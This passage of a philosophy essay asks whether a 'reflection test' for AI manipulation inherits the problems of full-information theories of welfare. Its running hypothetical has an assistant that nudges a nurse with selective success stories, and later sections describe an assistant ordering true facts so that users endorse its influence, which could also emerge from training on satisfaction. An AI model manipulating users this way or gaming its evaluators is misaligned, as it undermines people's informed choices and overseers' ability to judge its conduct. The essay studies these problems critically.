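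Fumagalli's defence is less convincing against the objection that preferring something, even when well informed, doesn't make it good. He argues that satisfying well-informed preferences tends to leave people better off than satisfying ill-informed ones. That is probably true, but it would also be true if informed preferences were merely a good guide to welfare. He adds that rival theories have disputed cases too. This is fair, but it doesn't show that his theory handles the cases raised against it.

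Fumagalli's defence gives up the ideal version, which he calls untenable, and sets aside the objections of Rosati, Loeb and Sobel because he treats them as aimed at that version. A reflection test could also give up the ideal version. Anthropic's clause on deception depends only on what someone would consent to if she understood what was happening, which requires far less than knowing every life she might lead. But then someone has to decide how much information is enough, and Fumagalli accepts that reconstructing preferences usually involves assumptions about what welfare is.

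### The inheritance argument

With both theories in view, the case for thinking that the reflection test inherits the older problems is easy to state:

1. The reflection test decides whether an influence is manipulative by what a counterfactual person would say, namely the person influenced, informed and reflecting well.
2. Full-information accounts decide what is good for someone by what the same counterfactual person would want.
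3. The main objections to full-information accounts are objections to relying on that counterfactual person.
4. Whatever is wrong with relying on her is wrong in any theory that relies on her.
5. So the main objections to full-information accounts are also objections to the reflection test.

The objections that premise 3 refers to are easiest to see in Dana's case. Equally good ways of informing her might lead to different answers (indeterminacy). Informing her might change what she is supposed to judge (the conditional fallacy). The process might also alter her so much that her verdict has no authority for the nurse, a worry that Rosati pressed against full-information accounts, and the assistant's influence may have altered her already. Finally, the test may be circular, because it may be impossible to say what counts as reflecting well without first deciding which influences she ought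 to reject.

The argument is valid, so a defender of the test has to deny a premise. Premise 2 is only loosely true. Both theories use the same kind of person, but she may know everything in a full-information account and only a few facts about a conversation in the test. The fewer facts she needs, the less the objections to omniscience matter, but she still has to know enough about the influence to judge it.

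Premise 3 is also too sweeping if "main objections" covers everything in the literature. Felicity's case depends on identifying valuing with belief, and it has no direct counterpart here, because the schema requires someone only to reject the influence, not to classify it as manipulation. A sceptic who thinks "manipulation" is an empty word can still object to being lied to. Other objections concern scope, since not every informed desire is about one's own good. A woman may give up her career to nurse a sick brother, fully informed and without regret, and be worse off for it. Dana might likewise reject the assistant's influence because her departure left the ward short of staff, which is a reason to regret leaving but no sign that anyone manipulated her. The test would have to exclude such reasons, however reliable the reflecting self was.

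Premise 4 is the most doubtful, because a standard that is too imprecise for one task may be precise enough for another. A counterfactual, better-informed version of a person may be unable to tell us which life would be best for her but still able to judge one influence on her.

### One influence and a veto

A full-information account requires comparing whole lives, because a person's good depends on how her life could go. The reflection test requires her to assess only a particular influence. To judge a shoe shop's false "last pair in stock" message, a customer needs to know that the shop had forty pairs and that the message was meant to hurry her. She doesn't need to imagine every life she might have led. This may reduce the problem of indeterminacy, since she has less to compare and fewer ways to compare it. It may also make her easier to recognise as the same person after she is informed,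 because learning about the forty pairs will hardly change what she cares about.

The influence on Dana is harder to isolate. Whether she minds the push may depend on whether the music course was worth taking, and she would need some idea of two careers, and of who she would become in each, to know that. Long relationships with an AI companion raise the same difficulty, because the influence is spread over years. So the advantage is greatest for brief, self-contained influences, many of which a process standard could identify anyway.

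The test may also require less than a theory of the good does. A theory of the good has to rank options, and ideally measure how much better one is than another, while the reflection test, worded as "would reject", needs only a yes or a no. Suppose that Dana could reflect in several acceptable ways, and that they lead her to rank five possible assistants differently, but that she rejects the one with the selective stories every time. The test then gives a clear verdict on that assistant even though her overall ranking is indeterminate. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule of drawing a conclusion only where a person's choices agree. It also has the same limitation, since the test gives no verdict when she rejects the influence on some ways of reflecting and accepts it on others.

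This defence doesn't work for Anthropic's reliance clause as written, because the clause depends on whether a person would endorse her reliance. It's not clear that a veto helps if the person has changed, since the influence may have worn down her willingness to object. The conditional fallacy may also remain a problem, because giving someone the information she needs to refuse can change what she is refusing.

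### A definition or a piece of evidence

So far the reflection test has served as a definition of manipulation, but it could instead serve as evidence of it. A fever is evidence of an infection, not the infection itself, and a doctor can use a thermometer while knowing that some infections cause no fever and some fevers have other causes. On this reading, Dana's predicted rejection is a reason to suspect manipulation, but something else, such as the selection of stories, makes the influence manipulative.

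Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson, whose view Fumagalli discusses, offer an alternative to full-information accounts. They hold that a person's preferences don't make up her welfare but are reliable indicators of it when she is trying to benefit herself and is a good judge of what benefits her. Similarly, a person's informed rejection of an influence would be good evidence that it was manipulative, provided she is responding to how it worked and is a good judge of such things.

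If the test is read this way, there is an immediate answer to Enoch. Informing the judge and giving her time to think makes sense for the same reason as charging the watch, because there is now something independent for her to get right. Indeterminacy becomes mixed evidence, which investigators deal with all the time. If informing her changes the case, the test gives a false reading, but evaluators may be able to learn when to expect one. Circularity may also matter less, because a useful indicator doesn't have to define what it indicates. But a changed judge is still a serious problem. If the assistant has taught Dana to see nothing wrong with what it did, her approval is poor evidence for much the same reason that it would be a poor definition.

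The evidential reading also needs an independent account of manipulation. Fumagalli raises a similar objection to Hausman and McPherson, arguing that without some theory of welfare, it is hard to establish whether preferences are good evidence of it or what to do when people are poor judges. Hausman answers that we can start from what we already know, such as that health and enjoyment generally contribute to welfare, without a finished theory. Anthropic's warning sign for manipulation already treats a person's expected reaction as evidence. Someone checking AI systems could test such evidence by starting with clear cases, such as invented deadlines and faked distress, and seeing whether informed people reject them. But Fumagalli replies that general knowledge like Hausman's gives no guidance where theories of welfare disagree. Theories of manipulation likewise disagree about guilt trips and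 encouragement timed to low moods, so an evaluator has no agreed answer against which to check the reflecting self's verdict.

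## When informed reflection gives no single answer

Different acceptable ways of reflecting may lead a person to different answers. This is the problem of indeterminacy. Asking what she would say on reflection may be like asking how a coin would have landed if you had tossed it yesterday. There may be no answer, because the toss could have gone either way. Indeterminacy is different from ignorance. An evaluator could know everything about Dana and still find no fact about whether she would reject what the assistant did.

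The philosopher J. David Velleman raised this problem in a 1988 paper on Brandt's theory. Nobody can know everything, so a person would need a very different mind to be fully informed. *Phenomenal Well-Being* (Campbell 2006) quotes Velleman's remark that "there may be many different alterations that would do the trick". Each alteration could leave her with different desires. A theorist can restore a single answer by choosing one alteration, but the choice may be arbitrary or made to get the result he wants.

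The answer a person reaches through informed reflection can vary with when she reflects, what experiences she has had, how the facts are presented to her, the order in which she takes them in, and her motives as she does so.

### A different judge at every age

*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) includes the objection that a person has "too many voices". Her outlook changes as she ages, so there is a different informed version of her for each moment of her life. In Campbell's example, Susan is fifty. If we inform Susan as she was at five, as she was at twenty and as she is now, we may get three opinions about what would be good for her. Susan at the end of her life may be the best judge because she has all her experience behind her, but her life could still go in many directions. There are therefore many possible older Susans to consult, and they may disagree too.

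In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author argue that the obvious replies all have problems. Picking one moment looks ad hoc. Combining the opinions requires some way to weigh a twenty-year-old's preference against a fifty-year-old's, which is as hard as comparing the welfare of two different people. And it would take a substantial argument to show that all the informed Susans would agree.

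The reflection test has an advantage here because an influence happens at a particular time. The evaluator can ask how Dana would have reacted to the facts when the assistant was influencing her, rather than at five or eighty. (Whether the musician she later became has any authority over the question is a separate matter.) But the influence lasted several weeks, and in that time Dana might have reacted differently to the same facts after a double shift than on a day off. This is much less of a problem for a shoe shop's false "last pair in stock" message, since a customer's outlook hardly changes between seeing the message and paying.

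### Experiences that don't fit in one mind

Some things are hard to know without living through them, so a judge who has to compare whole lives may need to experience each one herself. Sobel considered two ways she could do this.

Campbell explains why a person couldn't learn what each of her possible lives is like by living them in series and remembering each one as she starts the next. Suppose all of these lives include the year 1963, and President Kennedy is assassinated in several of them. The news will shock her the first time. In later lives she'll know it is coming, so she won't find out how it felt to someone who didn't.

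Alternatively, she could forget each life before starting the next and get all her memories back at the end. This keeps each life free from the influence of earlier ones, but as crazy88 and the co-author explain Sobel's objection, suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it. By then, all the lives together have shaped her outlook. If she remembers her contentment as a monk alongside thirty years of trading bonds, it may strike her as timidity, although it never seemed that way when she was a monk.

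Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995. As Norlin (1995) puts it in a review of her paper, choosing licorice ice cream over peach doesn't change which flavours you like, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness also means choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. Fully appreciating either life takes a certain sort of person. A judge who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own, and therefore no standpoint from which to prefer one.

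Norlin thinks this shows only that such a judge is very difficult to imagine, not that she is impossible. He also points out that the argument applies to people who know everything about their options, not to people who know as much as they can. Shemmer (2011), however, in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, accepts the argument as an objection to the theory as it is usually stated, because a person can't experience an event from two conflicting points of view at once.

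Campbell replies that the judge can compare lives in pairs, reliving them as often as she likes and forgetting in between. A life scores two points for each win and one for each tie. He grants that nobody could feel a sadist's delight in causing suffering and a philanthropist's delight in relieving it at the same moment. But he argues that we can still compare them, just as we know whether we prefer chocolate or strawberry ice cream without being able to fully appreciate both at once.

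This works for Campbell's purpose of ranking lives by how satisfying they feel. He takes that to be a fact about the lives, so he expects all competent judges to agree, at least roughly. He doesn't ask which life the judge would want, and he admits that the demand for a standpoint has more force when the judge's reaction determines what is valuable. If the reflection test is a definition of manipulation, Dana's reaction does determine whether the influence was manipulative. So Campbell's reply is more useful to someone who treats Dana's reaction as evidence of manipulation.

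This problem doesn't arise with brief influences like the shoe shop's lie, but it does in Dana's case, because the nurse can read about a musician's life but can't fully appreciate it without becoming more like the musician.

### The same fact in words and pictures

Even if two versions of Dana knew the same facts, they might have learned them in different forms, such as a sentence, a graph, a photograph or a story, and each form may move a person differently. Velleman raised this objection to Brandt, who wanted people to bring the relevant information to mind vividly.

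Suppose three in ten students leave Dana's course in the first year. She could read that figure, read that seven in ten stay, or watch a film of one student packing up her room. Each presentation is accurate, but the film will probably affect her most. Requiring the most vivid presentation wouldn't determine which one she should see, because a film about a student who stayed could be equally vivid. If she sees all of them, someone still has to decide how to divide her time between the films and the figures.

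Sobel later asked for accurate understanding, which would rule out a film that made leaving look far more common than it is. But several accurate presentations might still affect her in different ways.

Even when information is very simple, people's choices can depend on how it is worded. In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that the safer programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same average result. A different group was told that 400 people would die under the safer programme, and only 22% chose it. Both descriptions gave the same outcome, so telling people more about the programmes would not obviously show which answer was the informed one.

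### Starting motives and the order of learning

People who know the same facts may also want different things because their personalities differ. Noggle (1999) observes in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* that if he became more spiritual, he might want a life of meditation, and if he became more worldly, he might want to leave philosophy for an MBA. We can correct someone's beliefs without deciding how she should live, because a belief is correct if it is true. But we have no similar test for personality traits unless we already know what makes a life good.

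Keeping someone's traits fixed might not be enough to give a single answer. Shemmer imagines a fully informed person who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. Another version of him could presumably learn the same facts, reason just as well, and remain an unbeliever. If the reflection test requires only information and good reasoning, either version could be the reflecting self.

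Don Loeb added that a person's desires may depend on the order she learns things and how often she reviews them. Repetition can make her bored, bitter or indifferent. Order matters because people use earlier facts to interpret later ones. Someone who hears about a politician's bribes first may see the politician's good works as a cover for them, while someone who hears about the good works first may see the bribes as a lapse.

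Rinsing the mouth and varying the order work in Sobel's ice cream test because the taste of toothpaste isn't part of the taste of vanilla. But one fact can affect how we should judge another. If Dana has just learned that the assistant was selective with its stories, she has good reason to be suspicious of its other advice. Making her forget each fact before she learned the next would remove the effect of order but also keep her from putting the facts together, which is much of what reflecting means.

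Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who later helped write Anthropic's constitution, combined several of these worries in a thought experiment. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), he imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. "Galaxy Joe" shows him its ideal world, which is full of tiny mirrored machines computing something that no human could understand. Carlsmith could create that world or one of happy puppies playing in the grass, and Galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced Galaxy Joe. But he can't tell whether Galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong, and he doubts that there is an answer.

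He also describes a more ordinary case, a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. His informed self will say the book revealed a better way to live if that self has read it, but may call it brainwashing if he has only read about it. One possible sign of brainwashing is that the method would have worked with any message, as with an orator who could convince you of anything. But the novel might work only because of what it says. The sign is also present in attachments that aren't suspect, such as love of a home town, since people would have grown attached to a different town if they had grown up there.

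Carlsmith concludes that people can consult their hypothetical selves but have to choose how much authority to give them. This is sensible advice for someone deciding how to live, but it is less helpful to an evaluator, who would have to make that choice for Dana.

### When more truth leads to a worse choice

Adding true information doesn't always move people closer to the fully informed answer. An investor choosing between A and B expects A to return 1 and B to return 2, but the true returns are 1/2 and 2/3. She prefers B, as she would if she were fully informed. If she learns only B's true return, she will switch to A, the worse investment.

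| What she has learned | Her estimate for A | Her estimate for B | Her choice | What she actually gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 2 | B | 2/3 |
| The truth about B | 1 | 2/3 | A | 1/2 |
| The truth about both | 1/2 | 2/3 | B | 2/3 |

At the start she is too optimistic about both investments, but she ranks them correctly. Learning the truth about B reduces the sum of her two errors from 11/6 to 1/2. But she is still too optimistic about A, so she now ranks A above B and loses 1/6 by choosing it. If she had learned about A first, she would have chosen B throughout.

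Evidence is still usually worth having. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who reasons and chooses well can expect free evidence to help, or at least do no harm. But the evidence can lead her to a worse choice in a particular case, and his result doesn't apply to someone who takes evidence at face value when another person has selected it to mislead her.

Any practical reflection test will use limited information, as Fumagalli's theory of welfare does. Suppose an evaluator tells Dana how little most musicians earn but not that her hospital is about to close her ward. She knows more than before, but her answer may be further from the one she would give if she knew both facts.

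### Better off, as judged by themselves

Economists have had a similar argument about nudges, which change how people encounter their options without removing any or changing their cost much. A canteen can nudge its customers towards fruit by putting it before the cake. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea in their 2008 book *Nudge*, wanted nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

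A customer's judgement may depend on the nudge. She may take whichever she sees first, the fruit or the cake, and be equally content either way. Many behavioural economists would say that she has a true preference beneath these choices, which we can discover by removing the effects of her mistakes.

In a 2016 paper, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden rejected what they called preference purification, the attempt to find a person's underlying preferences by removing her errors of reasoning. They imagined someone with unlimited attention, memory and self-control who made no such errors. Reasoning well would not require her to want cake equally wherever it is displayed. Seeing it may make her want it more, which isn't a mistake. So removing her errors may not reveal any stable preference that is independent of framing.

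In a 2018 reply to Sugden, Sunstein accepted that the "as judged by themselves" standard sometimes gives no unique answer. He argued that many cases are easier because people often have a clear preference in advance, as when a driver uses satellite navigation to reach a place she has already chosen. Others know that they lack self-control and welcome help. Cases are difficult when people would be content with the result of either of two nudges, or when the nudge shapes the preference they judge it by. In such cases, he suggested examining people's welfare directly or finding out what informed, active choosers usually select.

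Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden show that good reasoning doesn't guarantee a stable preference, but this doesn't mean stable preferences are rare. A customer with a nut allergy will refuse the walnut cake wherever the canteen puts it. Similarly, most people would probably object to a false "last pair" message however they learned about it. Dana's case is more like Sunstein's difficult ones, since the assistant helped shape the preferences by which she judges it. Sunstein's suggestion about informed choosers would help only if they mostly agreed, and even then their choice might not suit her.

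### Three facts in six orders

To compare the possible repairs, suppose Dana learns three facts. The assistant left out the stories of everyone who went abroad and failed ("stories"). Most of those people say they would go again ("regrets"). Dana, rather than the assistant, usually raised the subject of leaving on her low evenings ("evenings").

These numbers are illustrative. The stories fact counts 3 points against the assistant, and the other two count 2 points each in its favour. Because early facts affect how Dana sees later ones, the first fact she considers counts three times, the second twice, and the third once. Dana endorses the influence if the total is positive and rejects it if the total is negative.

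| Order in which Dana learns the facts | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, regrets, evenings | −9 + 4 + 2 = −3 | Rejects |
| Stories, evenings, regrets | −9 + 4 + 2 = −3 | Rejects |
| Regrets, stories, evenings | 6 − 6 + 2 = 2 | Endorses |
| Evenings, stories, regrets | 6 − 6 + 2 = 2 | Endorses |
| Regrets, evenings, stories | 6 + 4 − 3 = 7 | Endorses |
| Evenings, regrets, stories | 6 + 4 − 3 = 7 | Endorses |

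If she first hears that the assistant left people out, the other facts sound like excuses, but if she hears something in its favour first, the omission looks more like carelessness. She learns the same three facts whatever the order, so telling her the rest of the truth can't resolve the disagreement the way it did for the investor.

One repair is to condemn only what every acceptable procedure rejects. Dana's assistant passes, because she endorses its influence in four orders. The rule works well for blatant manipulation, such as faked distress, which she would probably reject in any order. But a single lenient procedure is enough to save an influence, so the rule condemns less as the list of acceptable procedures grows. If each procedure had a 90% chance of rejecting an influence, independently of the others, six procedures would all reject it about 53% of the time, and twenty would do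 so only about 12% of the time. (Real procedures would tend to agree more than this, so the fall would be slower.)

The reverse rule would approve only what every acceptable procedure endorses, and the assistant fails under that rule. The two rules differ only when procedures disagree, so choosing between them means deciding who should get the benefit of the doubt. A company testing its own product has an obvious reason to prefer the more permissive rule, but there is a good case for the stricter one when an assistant talks to people who are tired and unhappy.

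A majority rule approves the assistant by four to two. A more elaborate version is the parliamentary model, inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which crazy88 and the co-author discuss as a way for an AI to learn what someone values. The AI would simulate versions of her that started from different times and developed along different paths, and let some of them vote and make trades. The model only has to define value accurately enough to guide the AI. But someone has to decide how to choose the members, and choosing them at random could lead to a "vote by the mad" if most of the person's possible lives would drive her insane.

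Dana's vote also depends on which procedures count. Suppose an evaluator decides that Dana could equally well watch the facts on film instead of reading them. The people who failed make a stronger impression on film, so the stories fact counts 5 points against the assistant instead of 3. In the filmed versions, she endorses the influence only in the two orders that leave the stories until last. Counting the six written and six filmed versions together, the vote is tied six to six. The result changed because the evaluator added procedures, even though the assistant did nothing different.

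The lack of a single answer may be harmless. A commenter on gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an online outline of Sobel's argument, compares this lack to the vagueness of "bald". A good definition of baldness shouldn't draw a sharp line between two heads that differ by a few hairs. Similarly, if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and some recommend another, we can say neither life is determinately better for her. Gwern traces Sobel's argument to the premise that a method for judging lives must never make a mistake. Without that premise, a method can be useful even if it gives no answer in some cases.

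This seems right as a point about definitions, and it means that indeterminacy alone doesn't refute the reflection test. But the comparison with baldness is imperfect. A man with thinning hair is somewhere between two clear cases, whereas Dana is clearly angry after some orders and clearly content after others. A developer also has to decide whether the assistant may keep behaving this way. "Neither manipulative nor not manipulative" doesn't settle that, so the test still needs a rule about the benefit of the doubt.

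The remaining repair is to limit the information to facts about the influence. This excludes the fact about regrets, which concerns how other people's lives turned out, and leaves two facts that Dana can hear in either order. If she hears about the stories first, her total is −6 + 2 = −4, and she rejects the influence. If she hears about the evenings first, her total is 4 − 3 = 1, and she endorses it. Her verdict still depends on the order, and with one order on each side, a majority rule no longer gives an answer.

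Limiting the information sharply reduces the number of possible orders. Ten facts can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, three in six, and a single fact in one. This makes limited information the most useful repair for short, simple influences, especially when combined with the rule of condemning whatever every procedure rejects. It helps much less with an assistant that has advised someone for weeks.

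### When the AI chooses the order

If an evaluator tells Dana the three facts in a random order, she has a one in three chance of rejecting the influence. If she instead asks the assistant what it did, it can always choose one of the four orders that lead her to endorse the influence, without saying anything false or leaving anything out. A rule that only required the assistant to disclose the facts would not prevent this.

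The assistant could do this without planning to. If developers trained it on users' satisfaction with its explanations, training would favour whichever order satisfied users most. A system that could predict a user's reactions could also search through many more orders than any person would consider. If it could also decide when to end the conversation, it could exploit partial information by telling the investor the truth about B and stopping there.

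How much this matters depends on how the test handles disagreement between procedures. If it condemns only what people would reject under every acceptable procedure, the assistant passes as long as one order of presenting the facts favours it. A majority rule is harder to exploit, provided that the assistant can't influence which procedures count. Under the strictest rule, which approves only what people would endorse under every procedure, the assistant gains nothing by choosing the order. But that rule would also condemn a good deal of honest advice, because even a kind and careful adviser may look bad if the least flattering fact comes first.

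The simplest protection is to stop the assistant from choosing the order of the facts. An evaluator could randomise the order, or fix it before knowing which orders favour the assistant. Dana could see all three facts on one page and reread them, although she would still have to read one first. A better option is for the evaluator to tell her that a different order might have changed her mind, then ask her again. If her answer stays the same, it deserves more confidence. Researchers can test whether people's answers do stay the same only by asking real people.

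A process standard could also forbid an assistant from choosing the order of facts to win approval. Choosing the order that way would count as steering with an agenda, whatever Dana thought of it. A supporter of the reflection test might instead ask whether Dana would reject being told the facts that way. But to answer, she would have to learn how the assistant chose the order, which adds a fourth fact and raises the number of possible orders to 24.

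## When being informed changes the case being judged

Even if every acceptable way of informing Dana led to the same answer, it might be an answer about the wrong case. The assistant influenced a nurse who didn't know how it chose its stories. Once informed, she does know, and telling selective stories to someone who knows about the selection is a different act. The philosopher Robert Shope found examples of this mistake in many parts of philosophy and named it the conditional fallacy in a 1978 paper.

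### The shy chameleon

Philosophers often explain a fact about something by what would happen to it in other circumstances. Suikkanen, in *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy*, sets out the general pattern, which in slightly simplified form is:

> X is F if and only if X would be G in circumstances C.

For example, on one account of colour, something is red if and only if it would look red to normal observers in good light. Mark Johnston's counterexample is a shy chameleon that blushes red whenever anyone looks at it. While unobserved, it is green, but it would look red if people looked at it, because their looking would change its colour. The account therefore wrongly implies that it is red already.

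Some changes are harmless. *The conditional fallacy* (Dever, Bonevac and Sosa, 2006) starts from two accounts of the same form. Sugar is soluble if it would dissolve when submerged, and a sleeper knows French if he would respond sensibly when addressed in it. The sleeper has to wake up before he can respond, but waking up doesn't teach him any French, so his answers still show what he knew while asleep.

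The circumstances can also distort the response instead of the fact. The blog post *dispositions and counterfactual* (2006) gives an example. If you ought to believe whatever your ideal self would believe, then you ought to believe that you are ideal, because she would correctly believe that about herself.

In *Contractualism for Us As We Are*, Southwood points out that these mistakes can go in either direction. An account may attribute a property that something lacks, such as redness to a green chameleon, or deny one that it has. In another example, which he borrows from Susan Wolf, a woman attacked in the street is too terrified even to consider screaming. If people can do whatever they would succeed in doing if they chose to, then she can scream. But she could choose to scream only if she were less frightened than she is.

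### Reasons that disappear

The fallacy is a familiar problem for theories about reasons for action. On one such theory, you have a reason to do something only if you would want to do it if you were fully informed and rational. Robert Johnson objected with the case of a man who believes that he is James Bond. The man has a good reason to see a psychiatrist, but if he were fully rational, he wouldn't have the delusion or want to see one, so the theory implies that he has no reason to go. Ordinary ignorance raises the same problem. As crazy88 and a co-author note, someone who wants to see a film has a reason to look up when it starts, but if she were fully informed, she would already know.

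One response is to give people less information. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, discusses Sobel's example of a food with such a peculiar taste that people are glad to have tried it once but never want it again. Only someone who has never eaten it has a reason to try it. Robertson replies that a person could know that the food has this peculiar taste, and that she has never tried it, without knowing what it tastes like. That is enough for her to see the point of trying it.

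Kate Manne used partial information in a similar way. On her theory, you have a reason to do something only if an ideal advisor could talk you into having at least some motivation to do it. A man who wants gin but has a glass of petrol has a reason to find out what is in the glass. If the advisor tells him everything, he has nothing left to find out. But if the advisor says only that the glass doesn't contain what he thinks, he will want to know more.

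Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, accepts this answer for the gin but describes a case it doesn't solve. A woman has been alone for a long time, and her loneliness gives her a good reason to ring an old friend. But even a short conversation exhausts her for weeks, so once she has talked to the advisor, she no longer wants to ring her friend. The consultation itself removes her reason, whatever the advisor says. An evaluator could run into the same problem with a lonely man who uses a companion chatbot. If she spends a friendly hour asking him whether he minds how it keeps him talking, he may be less lonely by the end and may care less about the chatbot's methods than he did the night before.

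### What changes once Dana knows

The reflection test follows the same pattern, and informing Dana could interfere with her verdict in at least three ways.

First, an informed Dana would be immune to the success stories, because each one would make her think of the people the assistant left out. If an evaluator asks whether she minds hearing such stories, she may see little to object to, since they can't sway her.

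Suikkanen finds a similar problem in a theory of Southwood's, on which an act is wrong if perfectly rational people, deliberating together, would agree to live by a code that forbids it. Such people would never settle a disagreement by coercion, and they would all know this. Suikkanen argues that they would therefore have no reason to forbid coercion, so the theory fails to count it as wrong. Southwood objects that a rule might help to keep these people from changing for the worse, and that it might express what they value, as a ban on torture can even where torture is very unlikely. An immune Dana could likewise resent being treated as someone to manipulate. So immunity makes the test more likely to miss manipulation, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

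Second, imagining an informed Dana removes the concealment. The assistant's conduct was wrong partly because Dana didn't know how it chose the stories. If her reflecting self imagines hearing them with that knowledge, she is imagining an assistant that explains how it chose them, which is a fairly honest way to advise someone.

Third, she no longer needs help. A person who knew everything about the course, the hospital and her own future would have no use for an assistant, even one that told her about the failures as well as the successes. Good advice would seem as pointless to her as the film times. If the test requires her endorsement, honest advice could count as manipulation. The "would reject" wording is safer here, since people don't usually object to something just because it is useless, though they may if it goes on for weeks.

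Two simpler cases show the errors. Suppose a sleep app tells a woman with insomnia to lie in bed and try to stay awake. This helps her sleep because she stops trying to fall asleep, but suppose it works only if nobody explains it. Her informed self knows the purpose of the instruction, so following it would only keep her up. She rejects it, and the test wrongly counts a harmless treatment as manipulative.

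Suppose a shopping app shows a clock counting down to the end of a sale, and the clock restarts whenever it reaches zero. A customer who doesn't know this hurries to buy a coat. If she knew, the clock wouldn't rush her, and she wouldn't mind having it on her screen. Because the test relies on this informed reaction, it misses an obvious trick.

Some philosophers have tried to repair the general pattern. David Lewis observes in *Finkish Dispositions* that dispositions come and go, as when glass-blowers anneal a new joint to make it less fragile. Suikkanen describes Lewis's repair as holding fixed, during the test, whatever underlies the disposition. We could ask how the chameleon would look to observers if its skin stayed as it is now. This is harder for Dana. The assistant's influence worked through her ignorance of how it chose the stories, so we would have to hold that ignorance fixed,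 and she can't learn how it chose them while remaining ignorant of it.

Crispin Wright's repair applies the account only to things already in the test circumstances. It avoids the wrong answer about the chameleon by giving none while nobody is looking. A test of manipulation repaired this way would apply only to people who already knew how an influence worked, who are the people who least need it.

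### The reflecting self as advisor

A better repair is to separate the person who judges from the person whose situation she judges. Railton did this when he asked what the informed Lonnie would want for the thirsty Lonnie. Michael Smith made the distinction explicit, using Gary Watson's example of a squash player with a terrible temper, who will hit her opponent if she crosses the court to shake hands after losing. A fully rational version of the player would stay calm, so she would want to shake hands herself, but she would want the actual player to go and cool off. In what Smith calls the example model, the actual self follows the ideal self's example, while in the advice model, the ideal self says what the actual self should do, given the actual self's faults.

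The reflection test can use the same distinction:

> An influence on a person is manipulative if and only if her reflecting self would reject its use on her as she actually is.

As in Railton's version, Dana's reflecting self judges what the assistant did to the tired nurse. That nurse still doesn't know about the selection, and honest advice is still useful to her. The repair also corrects the verdicts on both apps. The informed insomniac can approve of giving the instruction to someone who needs sleep and doesn't know the secret, and the informed shopper can object to using the clock to hurry someone who believes it.

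The advice model largely answers the conditional fallacy, but it requires the reflecting self to take an interest in someone whose problems she doesn't share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) mentions a puzzle raised by the philosopher Matthew Bedke, who asks why a person's ideal self would have any desires about what her actual self does. Shemmer adds that even if she has such desires, they may not be kind. A man may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but that doesn't make the extra cleaning good for the neighbour. If an ideal self wants leisure for herself and hard work for her actual self, we should conclude that the ideal self is perverse, not that hard work would be good for the actual self.

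The obvious solution is to require the advisor to be benevolent. Shemmer points out that this would make a theory of well-being circular, because being benevolent means trying to promote someone's well-being. A test of manipulation isn't meant to explain well-being, so it can use an account of well-being from elsewhere. But a benevolent advisor may be too willing to approve of manipulation.

### Tricked for her own good

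Suppose a friend gets the squash player off the court by falsely telling her that someone is towing her car. Her ideal self, who knows what would have happened at the net, would probably thank him. The lie may be justified, and if so, a test for objectionable manipulation can reasonably allow it. But the reasoning that excuses this friend also applies to less urgent cases.

Suppose that the music course really would be good for Dana, and that her advisor cares mostly about results. She values Dana's going at 10 points and counts being tricked as a loss of 3. The selective stories give an 80% chance that Dana will go. If honest advice would give only a 40% chance, then the stories are worth an extra 4 points, which is more than the 3 they cost, and the advisor approves of them. If honest advice would give a 70% chance, the stories add only 1 point, and she rejects them. (The numbers are made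 up, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.)

The same trick is therefore manipulative if Dana responds well to honest advice, but not if she responds badly. This seems backwards, because people who are exhausted, frightened or confused are often the hardest to reach with a careful explanation, and the test would protect them least. It would also suit a developer who trusted its product to identify what was good for people.

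Southwood describes a related mistake, the concessional fallacy, in which a theory gives the wrong answer because it makes too many allowances for people as they are. Suppose well-off people ought to give a certain share of their income to those in dire need, but hardly any do. If ideal people who knew this had to agree on rules for living in our circumstances, they might settle for a smaller share. Southwood replies that even if we won't give the full share as things are, we might if we had agreed to a rule requiring it.

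A similar check would make Dana's advisor less permissive. The advisor may know that Dana tends to ignore cautious advice, but Dana might still have listened to a patient and honest account of the course. If she would have, the assistant had no need to trick her. The check still allows trickery in cases where honesty would have failed.

Even then, the advisor could object. Southwood notes that an ideal self can want her actual self to do something, such as give more to charity, while knowing that she won't. Similarly, informed Dana could want the nurse to hear the truth while knowing that the nurse would then make the wrong decision. But she would want this only if she cared about something other than results.

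### A judge too far above

The more an advisor knows, the harder it may be for her to take her actual self's point of view seriously. Sobel objects that an ideal advisor might think her actual self would be better off dead. As crazy88 and the co-author explain, she has experienced life at a level her actual self can't reach, so she might see her actual self's life as we would see our own after an accident that caused severe mental damage. We might judge it by how much we had lost and overlook how good it still was.

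An advisor doesn't have to go that far to be a poor judge of manipulation. Parents distract toddlers, tell them that the biscuits have run out, and let them believe that going to bed was their own idea. Few parents feel bad about this, because they know so much better. If Dana's reflecting self is as far above the nurse as a parent is above a toddler, the reflecting self may think selective stories are a sensible way to handle the nurse. The nurse would be right to resent this, because she is an adult deciding how to live, and adults are normally entitled to make their own mistakes.

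The reflection test can avoid much of this problem by requiring less knowledge. Robertson suggests that an ideal advisor may need only to be relevantly informed, and could sometimes recognise a person's ignorance while sharing it. Dana's advisor could know how the assistant chose its stories and when it encouraged her, without knowing how the course would turn out. The advisor would be about as wise as the nurse, but better informed about the assistant, and couldn't excuse the assistant on the grounds that the course turned out well.

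### Judging the means apart from the outcome

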